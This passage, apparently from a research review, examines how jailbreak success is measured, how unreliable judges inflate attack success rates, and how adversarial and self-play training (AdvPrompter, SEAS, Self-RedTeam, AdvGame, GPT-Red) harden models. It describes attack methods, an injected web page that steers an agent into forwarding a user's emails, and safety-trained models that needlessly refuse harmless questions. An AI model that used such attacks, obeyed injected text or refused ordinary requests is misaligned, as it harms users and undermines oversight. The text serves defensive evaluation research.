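Extra attempts add little on requests that would have succeeded anyway, so when the chance of success varies between requests, the total number of requests that succeed is always lower than if every request had the average chance.

The two published figures don't show how much the chance of success varied between film endings. They would fit a chatbot that never reveals 12% of the endings and has a 38% chance of revealing each of the others on any attempt. A chatbot with a 5% chance of revealing each of 20% of the endings, and a 40.5% chance for each of the rest, would fit almost as well. The difference matters to a developer because after 100 attempts an attacker would have 88% of the endings from the first chatbot but nearly all of them from the second.

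Judges' mistakes also build up over repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 3% of failed replies, and the chatbot never gives away a certain ending. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it records at least one false success in ten attempts is $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or 26%. In 100 attempts it is 95%. Real errors are not independent, because a judge that handles one plain refusal correctly will usually handle the next one correctly too. But a method that relies on many attempts still has more chances to benefit from a mistake.

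Nguyen and colleagues showed both effects without a jailbreak. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7b-chat 100 times, unchanged, with the usual randomness in its replies. In their main test, which drew one reply to each unchanged request, none of the three judges recorded a success. With 100 replies, the keyword list found at least one success for every request, a trained classifier for 80%, and a model applying StrongREJECT's rubric for 50%. One of the researchers read the replies and informally estimated 42%. Repetition alone therefore seems to have produced some real answers, along with many replies wrongly counted as successes. An attack that needs 100 attempts should be compared with sending the unchanged request 100 times.

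### When one success is enough

Paulus and colleagues defend ASR@k by arguing that a real attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. That is right for many secrets. Someone who gets the ending of *The Glass Harbour* on the tenth attempt knows it as well as someone who got it on the first, and has lost only a little time to the nine refusals.

The argument depends on the attacker being able to recognize the right answer. If ten replies describe four different endings, the attacker needs another source to find out which is true. The argument also depends on the provider letting the attacker continue. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that a provider could notice and filter a stream of very similar prompts. Against such a provider, one prompt that takes a long time to produce but usually works may be more useful than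 a hundred quickly produced prompts that seldom work.

Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that sets the request in a nested science-fiction story with one that repeatedly rewords it. When the story attack was allowed one reply and the rewording attack up to 25, their success rates were 32% and 64%. When each was allowed at most five, the rates were 66% and 16%. The second test also gave the rewording attack fewer starting points, so the number of replies doesn't account for the whole reversal.

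A developer can avoid much of this confusion by publishing the success rate for each number of attempts, starting from one. Paulus and colleagues plotted these rates for Vicuna-7b, but they used the keyword list to judge success.

### The wider critique of jailbreak tests

In March 2025, Beyer and colleagues argued that small datasets and inconsistent methods, as well as unreliable judges, sometimes made it impossible to compare attacks or defences fairly.

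Most sets of harmful requests contain between 100 and 500 prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%, even if the requests are a fair sample of what attackers ask. Often the sample isn't fair. For example, Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions.

Small technical choices also affect the measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with several settings that a careful researcher might have chosen, such as different ways of storing the weights or filtering unusual characters. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Removing the system prompt lowered it to 47%.

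Beyer and colleagues also ran two respected judges, HarmBench's classifier and the small trained version of StrongREJECT, on more than five million replies. The judges' success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular target models. Both judges do well on average in their makers' tests, but a judge with a good average can still make large errors on one kind of attack. Beyer and colleagues recommend using more than one judge and having a person check about 100 replies whenever someone proposes a new attack or defence.

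The same paper also presents two arguments against its position. Small tests take few resources and still reveal large improvements, and image generation advanced quickly even though its measures disagreed with human taste. Both points are fair, but they apply mostly to large differences and do little to support a claim that one method beats another by three points on 104 requests.

### Judges under scrutiny in 2026

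The most negative results came from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), in which people labelled 6,642 replies that the trained version of StrongREJECT had marked as harmful. They judged only 1,437 of them (22%) to be harmful. (The paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.) Their standard wasn't especially strict, since they counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its information was wrong.

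The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Checking whether they agreed helped little, because they sometimes all made the same mistake.

Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, had the highest success rate in one comparison before the researchers corrected for these errors. It came last after they multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its apparent successes that people had confirmed.

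Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, reached a much more favourable verdict. On 400 replies that people had labelled, StrongREJECT's rubric was right 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. JADES, the best of the six judges, was right 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks as successes. It breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. For a request about a film, it might ask separately who dies, who is guilty and what happens in the last scene. The team that built JADES also created the set of 400 replies, which may have favoured it, but JADES also came first on another team's set.

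These findings are less contradictory than they look. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined only replies that one judge had already marked as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The results also depend on how many replies are real successes. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and, like JADES, wrongly marks 5.8% of failures as successes. If 20 of every 100 replies are real successes, about 80% of the successes it reports will be real. If only 1 in 100 is, about 14% will be. A judge can therefore be accurate on a mixed set of replies and still be wrong about most of the successes it reports against a well-defended model.

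Some of the judge's error is random. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points but did not change the attacks' ranking. When the researchers removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, the drop disappeared. The test set had only ten prompts, and repeating a verdict can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

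The choice of judge model can matter far more. In October 2026, Davis and colleagues asked three small models the same plain question, whether a reply complied with the request. An improved version of GCG had a reported success rate of 6% with one model as judge and 88% with another. Each model also guided its own run of the attack, so differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

Davis and colleagues propose a judge that would catch changed requests like those in AdvPrompter's results. A language model is given only the reply and infers the question it answers. Another step produces five similar but different questions. The judge then checks, in separate comparisons, whether the reconstructed question matches the original better than each alternative does. If a chatbot is asked for the ending of *The Glass Harbour* but names the director of *Eleven Keys*, the reconstructed question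 will be "Who directed *Eleven Keys*?", which doesn't match the original request.

With this method, the gap between the highest and lowest success rates for the improved GCG shrank from 82 points to 12. The new judge almost never labeled a refusal a success, but it missed many real successes, especially when an answer was too incomplete to show what the question was. The judge is therefore more useful for checking a claim that an attack works than for showing that a model is safe.

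### Which claims about fast generators hold up

A trained generator's speed and the low perplexity of its suffixes don't depend on the judge. The benefit of repeated attempts also remains on the weaker models. Under StrongREJECT, giving AdvPrompter ten attempts instead of one raised its score from 22.7 to 72.8 on Vicuna-7b and from 35.1 to 85.5 on Mistral-7b. Some of that gain may come from the judge's mistakes adding up over more attempts, but probably not most of it, since real successes were common on both models.

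AdvPrompter did not consistently write better suffixes than the older methods. With one attempt under the stricter judge, it came last on Vicuna-7b and second on Mistral-7b. With ten attempts, it led by about one point on Vicuna-7b and trailed GCG by about four on Mistral-7b.

Trained generators can get real answers from better-defended models, but results are mixed. When Basani and Zhang used StrongREJECT to score attacks on Llama models, AdvPrompter did poorly and their own method, GASP, did only moderately well. ADV-LLM often succeeded with a single suffix under a strict GPT-4 judge, but far less often on requests outside its training list.

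AdvPrompter's most impressive improvement, from 7.7% to 46.1% on Llama-2-7b-chat after a warm start, depends on the keyword list, because Paulus and colleagues rescored only the results for Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7b. Llama-2 is also the target where false successes are most likely to outnumber real ones. One person could check the 46.1% figure in an afternoon by reading the replies to the roughly 48 requests with an apparent success.

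## Whether generated attacks make models safer

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The developer of the film chatbot would collect prompts that might get it to reveal an ending, pair each with a refusal, and train the chatbot on the pairs. This takes many varied prompts, because a chatbot trained only on requests from film clubs may learn to refuse those requests but still reveal endings to everyone else.

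Speed matters more for making models safer than for testing them, where a few successful attacks may be enough to show a fault. At the published speeds, GCG would take about 29 days to find 2,000 suffixes one by one, and AdvPrompter would take about 17 hours, nearly all of it training. Human testers who needed 15 minutes for each successful jailbreak would take 500 hours to produce 2,000.

People can write attacks on this scale, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022. But a developer needs new attacks whenever the model changes, and OpenAI says that human red-teaming can't supply the volume and variety that training requires. Slow search has also been an obstacle. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out that a single attack took hours in some earlier attempts.

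### AdvPrompter's attacks as training data

Paulus and colleagues tried adversarial training on Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7b. For each model, its AdvPrompter wrote 2,000 adversarial prompts, which they paired with refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide..." They fine-tuned the model on one pass through this set, then attacked it again with the same AdvPrompter. The table shows attack success rates on the 104 validation requests and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

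| Model | Six attempts | One attempt | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b, before | 81.8% | 43.3% | 47.1 |
| Vicuna-7b, after | 3.8% | 0.9% | 46.9 |
| Mistral-7b, before | 93.3% | 58.7% | 59.4 |
| Mistral-7b, after | 1.9% | 0.0% | 59.1 |

On Mistral-7b, the generator succeeded on two of the requests within six attempts after the training, down from 97 before it. The keyword list used to judge success may overstate the improvement, because the training taught the models to produce the phrases on that list. A reply that apologized and then answered would count as a refusal.

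Paulus and colleagues then trained the generator further against each fine-tuned model. Its attacks became effective again, but only about a third as effective as on the original model. If that ratio held exactly for Mistral-7b, the generator would succeed on about 20% of requests at the first attempt, compared with none before retraining.

The gap arises because the old generator had learned what worked on the old model, and fine-tuning taught the new model to refuse those attacks. If the film chatbot has learned to refuse requests that mention archives and lectures, a generator that keeps writing such requests will fail every time. After more training, the generator may discover that the chatbot still gives endings to people who say they are writing subtitles. The threefold reduction is therefore a better guide to how much safer the model became, since real attackers also change their methods.

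### What a knowledge test misses

MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions. A loss of 0.3 points shows that Mistral-7b kept nearly all of its knowledge, but a model could score just as well and still refuse harmless questions, such as who directed *The Glass Harbour*. Needless refusals were a particular risk here because all 2,000 training examples ended in a refusal. Paulus and colleagues didn't report how often the fine-tuned models refused harmless requests.

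Other experiments show that a model's MMLU score can stay almost the same while the model answers fewer harmless requests. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model against an attacker twice its size. The Qwen model's MMLU score went from 73.5 to 73.3, but on one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the share it answered fell from 99.2% to 88.8%.

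Liu and colleagues applied LAT, one of the defences that Li and colleagues' human testers had broken, to Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks then almost never drew harmful replies from the model, but it answered only 0.4% of the harmless questions in a test called XSTest, down from 92.4%. The test includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, which is a routine computing task. A developer who counted only successful attacks would have rated the model excellent even though it was nearly useless.

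### Training both sides against each other

Paulus and colleagues ran one cycle of attack and defence and left more to later research. Diao, Li and colleagues (2024) ran three in *SEAS*, starting with a version of Llama-3-8B that had no safety training. In each round, the attacker wrote 25,000 prompts and the target replied to each one five times. A safety classifier labelled the 125,000 replies. The attacker then trained on pairs of successful and failed prompts, while the target trained on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. Diao and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the target's training to preserve its general abilities.

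After three rounds, attacks from the project's test set succeeded on the target 7.0% of the time, down from 62.2%. Needless refusals on XSTest stayed about the same. The researchers also had people write 300 harmless prompts in the style of attacks, and the target refused fewer of these as training went on.

In SEAS, each side trains against a version of its opponent that will soon be outdated. Self-play avoids this by training the attacker and defender at the same time. In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues' version, one model plays both roles. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it, the defender replies, and a judge decides which side wins.

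The harmless requests stop the chatbot from winning by refusing everything. The attacker might rewrite "Who directed *The Glass Harbour*?" to make it look like an attempt to extract the ending. If the chatbot refuses, the attacker gets a reward and the chatbot gets a penalty. When a request really does seek the ending, a refusal gets the chatbot the reward and the attacker the penalty.

Liu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simplified game in which the attacker's gain is always the defender's loss:

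$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(a,d)\right]$$

Here $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the attacker's and defender's strategies, $a$ is the attacker's prompt, $d$ is the defender's reply, and $r$ is the judge's score, which is negative for an unsafe reply and zero for a plain refusal. Suppose the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender could always refuse and score zero, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could switch to that prompt and push the score below zero. But the attacker can't gain by switching at equilibrium, so every reply must be safe.

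The proof doesn't show that training reaches this equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching it is hard in practice. "Safe" means only that the judge scores the reply as safe. The rewards used in training are more complicated than those in the proof, and a trained attacker explores only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

Some of AdvPrompter's inventors dispute the design. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that attack and defence are not exact opposites. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, and the defender learns little from that. Their system, AdvGame, rewards the attacker only for getting an answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one. An attack gains no advantage by changing the meaning of the request, which corrects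 a fault in AdvPrompter.

AdvGame also uses separate models for the two roles, because a model that can write harmful attacks on request is unsafe to deploy as a chatbot. When one model plays both roles, its safety training can also interfere with writing attacks. Liu and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B refused to write roughly a quarter of its attacks, though their Qwen models almost never refused. They chose a single model because it needs less memory and because they wanted the model to find and correct its own blind spots.

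Bullwinkel and colleagues compared these systems with their own, AdvGRPO, using Qwen2.5-7B as the defender in every case. The attacks in the table come from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 85.9% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 81.2% |
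| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 31.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 21.2% | 93.6% |

AdvGame gave by far the best protection, but the model refused many more harmless questions. The larger AdvGRPO attacker produced a safer defender than the smaller one, but that defender also refused slightly more harmless questions. The figures for Self-RedTeam are in dispute. Bullwinkel and colleagues took them from the AdvGame paper, but Liu and colleagues report that their version of the same model answered 96.0% of the XSTest questions, slightly more than before training.

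Liu and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the attacker keeps changing. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-14B against a fixed set of attacks and another through self-play. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks, and 37.2% after self-play. The two trained versions did equally well on the DAN collection of jailbreaks. Self-play took about 45% longer, though the difference almost disappeared for Llama when both versions also trained on ordinary conversations.

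### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

OpenAI has applied self-play on a much larger scale, though its results mostly concern prompt injection, not jailbreaks.

Suppose an agent has to summarize a web page that reviews *The Glass Harbour*, and GPT-Red controls part of the page. GPT-Red earns a reward if it gets the agent to do something the user didn't ask for, such as forwarding the user's emails. It earns nothing if it breaks the rules of the exercise, for instance by altering a part of the page that a real attacker couldn't reach. The agent earns its reward by resisting the attack and finishing the summary, so it can't do well by refusing to read web pages.

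OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once. In early trials with a single defender, the company found that the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. OpenAI calls the project the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

Once GPT-Red was trained, OpenAI used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. For one set of tests, the company ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and held back the stronger half. Weaker versions of GPT-Red had contributed to several earlier models.

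In July 2026 OpenAI reported that, on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. In direct prompt injection, the user writes the hostile text. The ratio alone doesn't show how safe the model is, because a sixfold reduction could mean a fall from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

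The 0.05% is an average over single attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of GPT-Red's attacks. A smaller experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. OpenAI trained copies of a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model told to attack, the same model allowed to test and revise its attacks, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Training against the self-play attacker produced the most robust defender, and did so fastest.

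OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not decline and that it did well on tests for needless refusals, but the announcement gives no figures. The reward for finishing the original task should discourage needless refusals, though only on tasks like those in training.

### Attackers the model has not met

A model that resists the attacker it trained with may still be vulnerable to another. To test this, Diao and colleagues ran every version of their attacker against every version of their target, both in the main experiment with Llama and in a smaller one with Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows how often each attacker succeeded against the target before the first round and after the last.

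| Attacker | Llama target, before | Llama target, after | Qwen target, before | Qwen target, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 3.1% | 32.9% | 0.2% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 7.1% | 51.4% | 0.8% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 24.9% | 55.6% | 1.3% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 74.0% | 57.0% | 1.1% |

The round 2 attacker succeeded a quarter of the time against the final Llama target, which had been trained on its attacks. After one more round of training, the attacker succeeded 74% of the time. The original attacker succeeded only 3.1% of the time, so testing with it alone would have made the target seem very safe.

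Diao and colleagues describe the Qwen results as consistent with these, but the last column looks very different. The final Qwen target resisted even the newest attacker almost completely. The target may have been safer, or the attacker may have been weak. Against a target with no safety training, the Qwen attacker never exceeded a 57% success rate, while the Llama attacker reached 95%, so a weak attacker is probably at least part of the explanation.

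Training against one attacker gives some protection from others. Self-play roughly halved PAIR's success rate against Liu and colleagues' Qwen2.5-14B, from 21.8% to 10.8%, although PAIR was not used in training. It helped less against the multi-turn attack XTeaming, whose success rate fell from 76% to 66% on the 14B model and from 88% to 80% on the 7B version. Liu and colleagues' attacker sends only a single message, which may be why the defending model learned little about long conversations.

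OpenAI's evidence is also mixed. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in the dataset from the human prompt injection contest, apart from one that the judge had wrongly marked as a success. But people wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so they couldn't revise them after seeing it refuse. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios and could revise them, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. On the strongest attacks and the types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, the share of attacks GPT-5.6 resisted ranged from just over 50% to 89%. OpenAI had chosen these tests to be hard, and ran them without the extra safeguards in its products.

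None of these figures comes from a test equivalent to AdvPrompter's retraining test. GPT-Red could revise its attacks on GPT-5.6, but OpenAI hasn't published results for a GPT-Red trained further against that model. The 0.05% is therefore more comparable to AdvPrompter's 1.9% than to its threefold reduction, and a retrained GPT-Red would probably succeed more often.

Past defences give reason to expect this. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 of them, including some that relied on training against attacks. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The retrained Jailbreak-Zero attacker also kept most of its success after two rounds of safety training.

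The variety of the training attacks probably affects how well the protection carries over to other attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker came to rely on a few ways of framing a request. After training, 24% of the DAN jailbreaks still worked on their best defender, compared with 39% before, and they suspect this was because the range of training attacks was narrow. They suggest adding jailbreaks from other sources, which could include human attacks a developer has already collected.

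OpenAI uses other tests alongside GPT-Red. Its safety report on GPT-5.6 describes testing by experts and outside groups, and more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks. By comparison, training AdvPrompter took about 32 A100-equivalent GPU hours. OpenAI continues automated testing after release. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces the attack, works on a fix and tests again.

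### Publishing an attack generator or keeping it private

Paulus and colleagues published AdvPrompter's code, and AdvGame's code is also public. OpenAI has kept GPT-Red internal. The researchers who released their code and OpenAI both want to make models safer, but they disagree about whether publishing an attack generator does more good than keeping it private.

Publishing these methods lets smaller developers test and retrain their models without building a generator from scratch. Other researchers can run a published method on newer models or with a stricter judge, and this has exposed several of AdvPrompter's weaknesses. Diao and colleagues released their code and data so that others could check and repeat their results.

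An attacker can use the same code. AdvPrompter takes few resources to train, and its suffixes worked on commercial chatbots it wasn't trained against. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their data to train a harmful model and say they will restrict access to the attacks their system generated.

When self-play uses one model as both attacker and defender, anyone who downloads the safer chatbot also gets the attacker. Liu and colleagues plan to make users accept conditions before downloading their model. They also suggest instructing the model to refuse requests to write attacks, and running a separate safety classifier alongside it because a determined user could get around the instructions.

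OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because it deliberately trained the model to be malicious. This keeps that ability from criminals, while the public still benefits from the resistance GPT-Red gives GPT-5.6. The argument for secrecy is stronger for GPT-Red than for AdvPrompter because few organizations could afford to repeat GPT-Red's training. A capable programmer could rebuild AdvPrompter from its published description, so withholding the code would delay an attacker only briefly.

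Because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red secret, outsiders also can't check the 0.05% figure or use GPT-Red to test other companies' models. OpenAI could reduce this problem without releasing the weights by running GPT-Red on models that other developers submit, or by letting vetted testers use it under supervision, much as Gray Swan limits its private contests to vetted participants.
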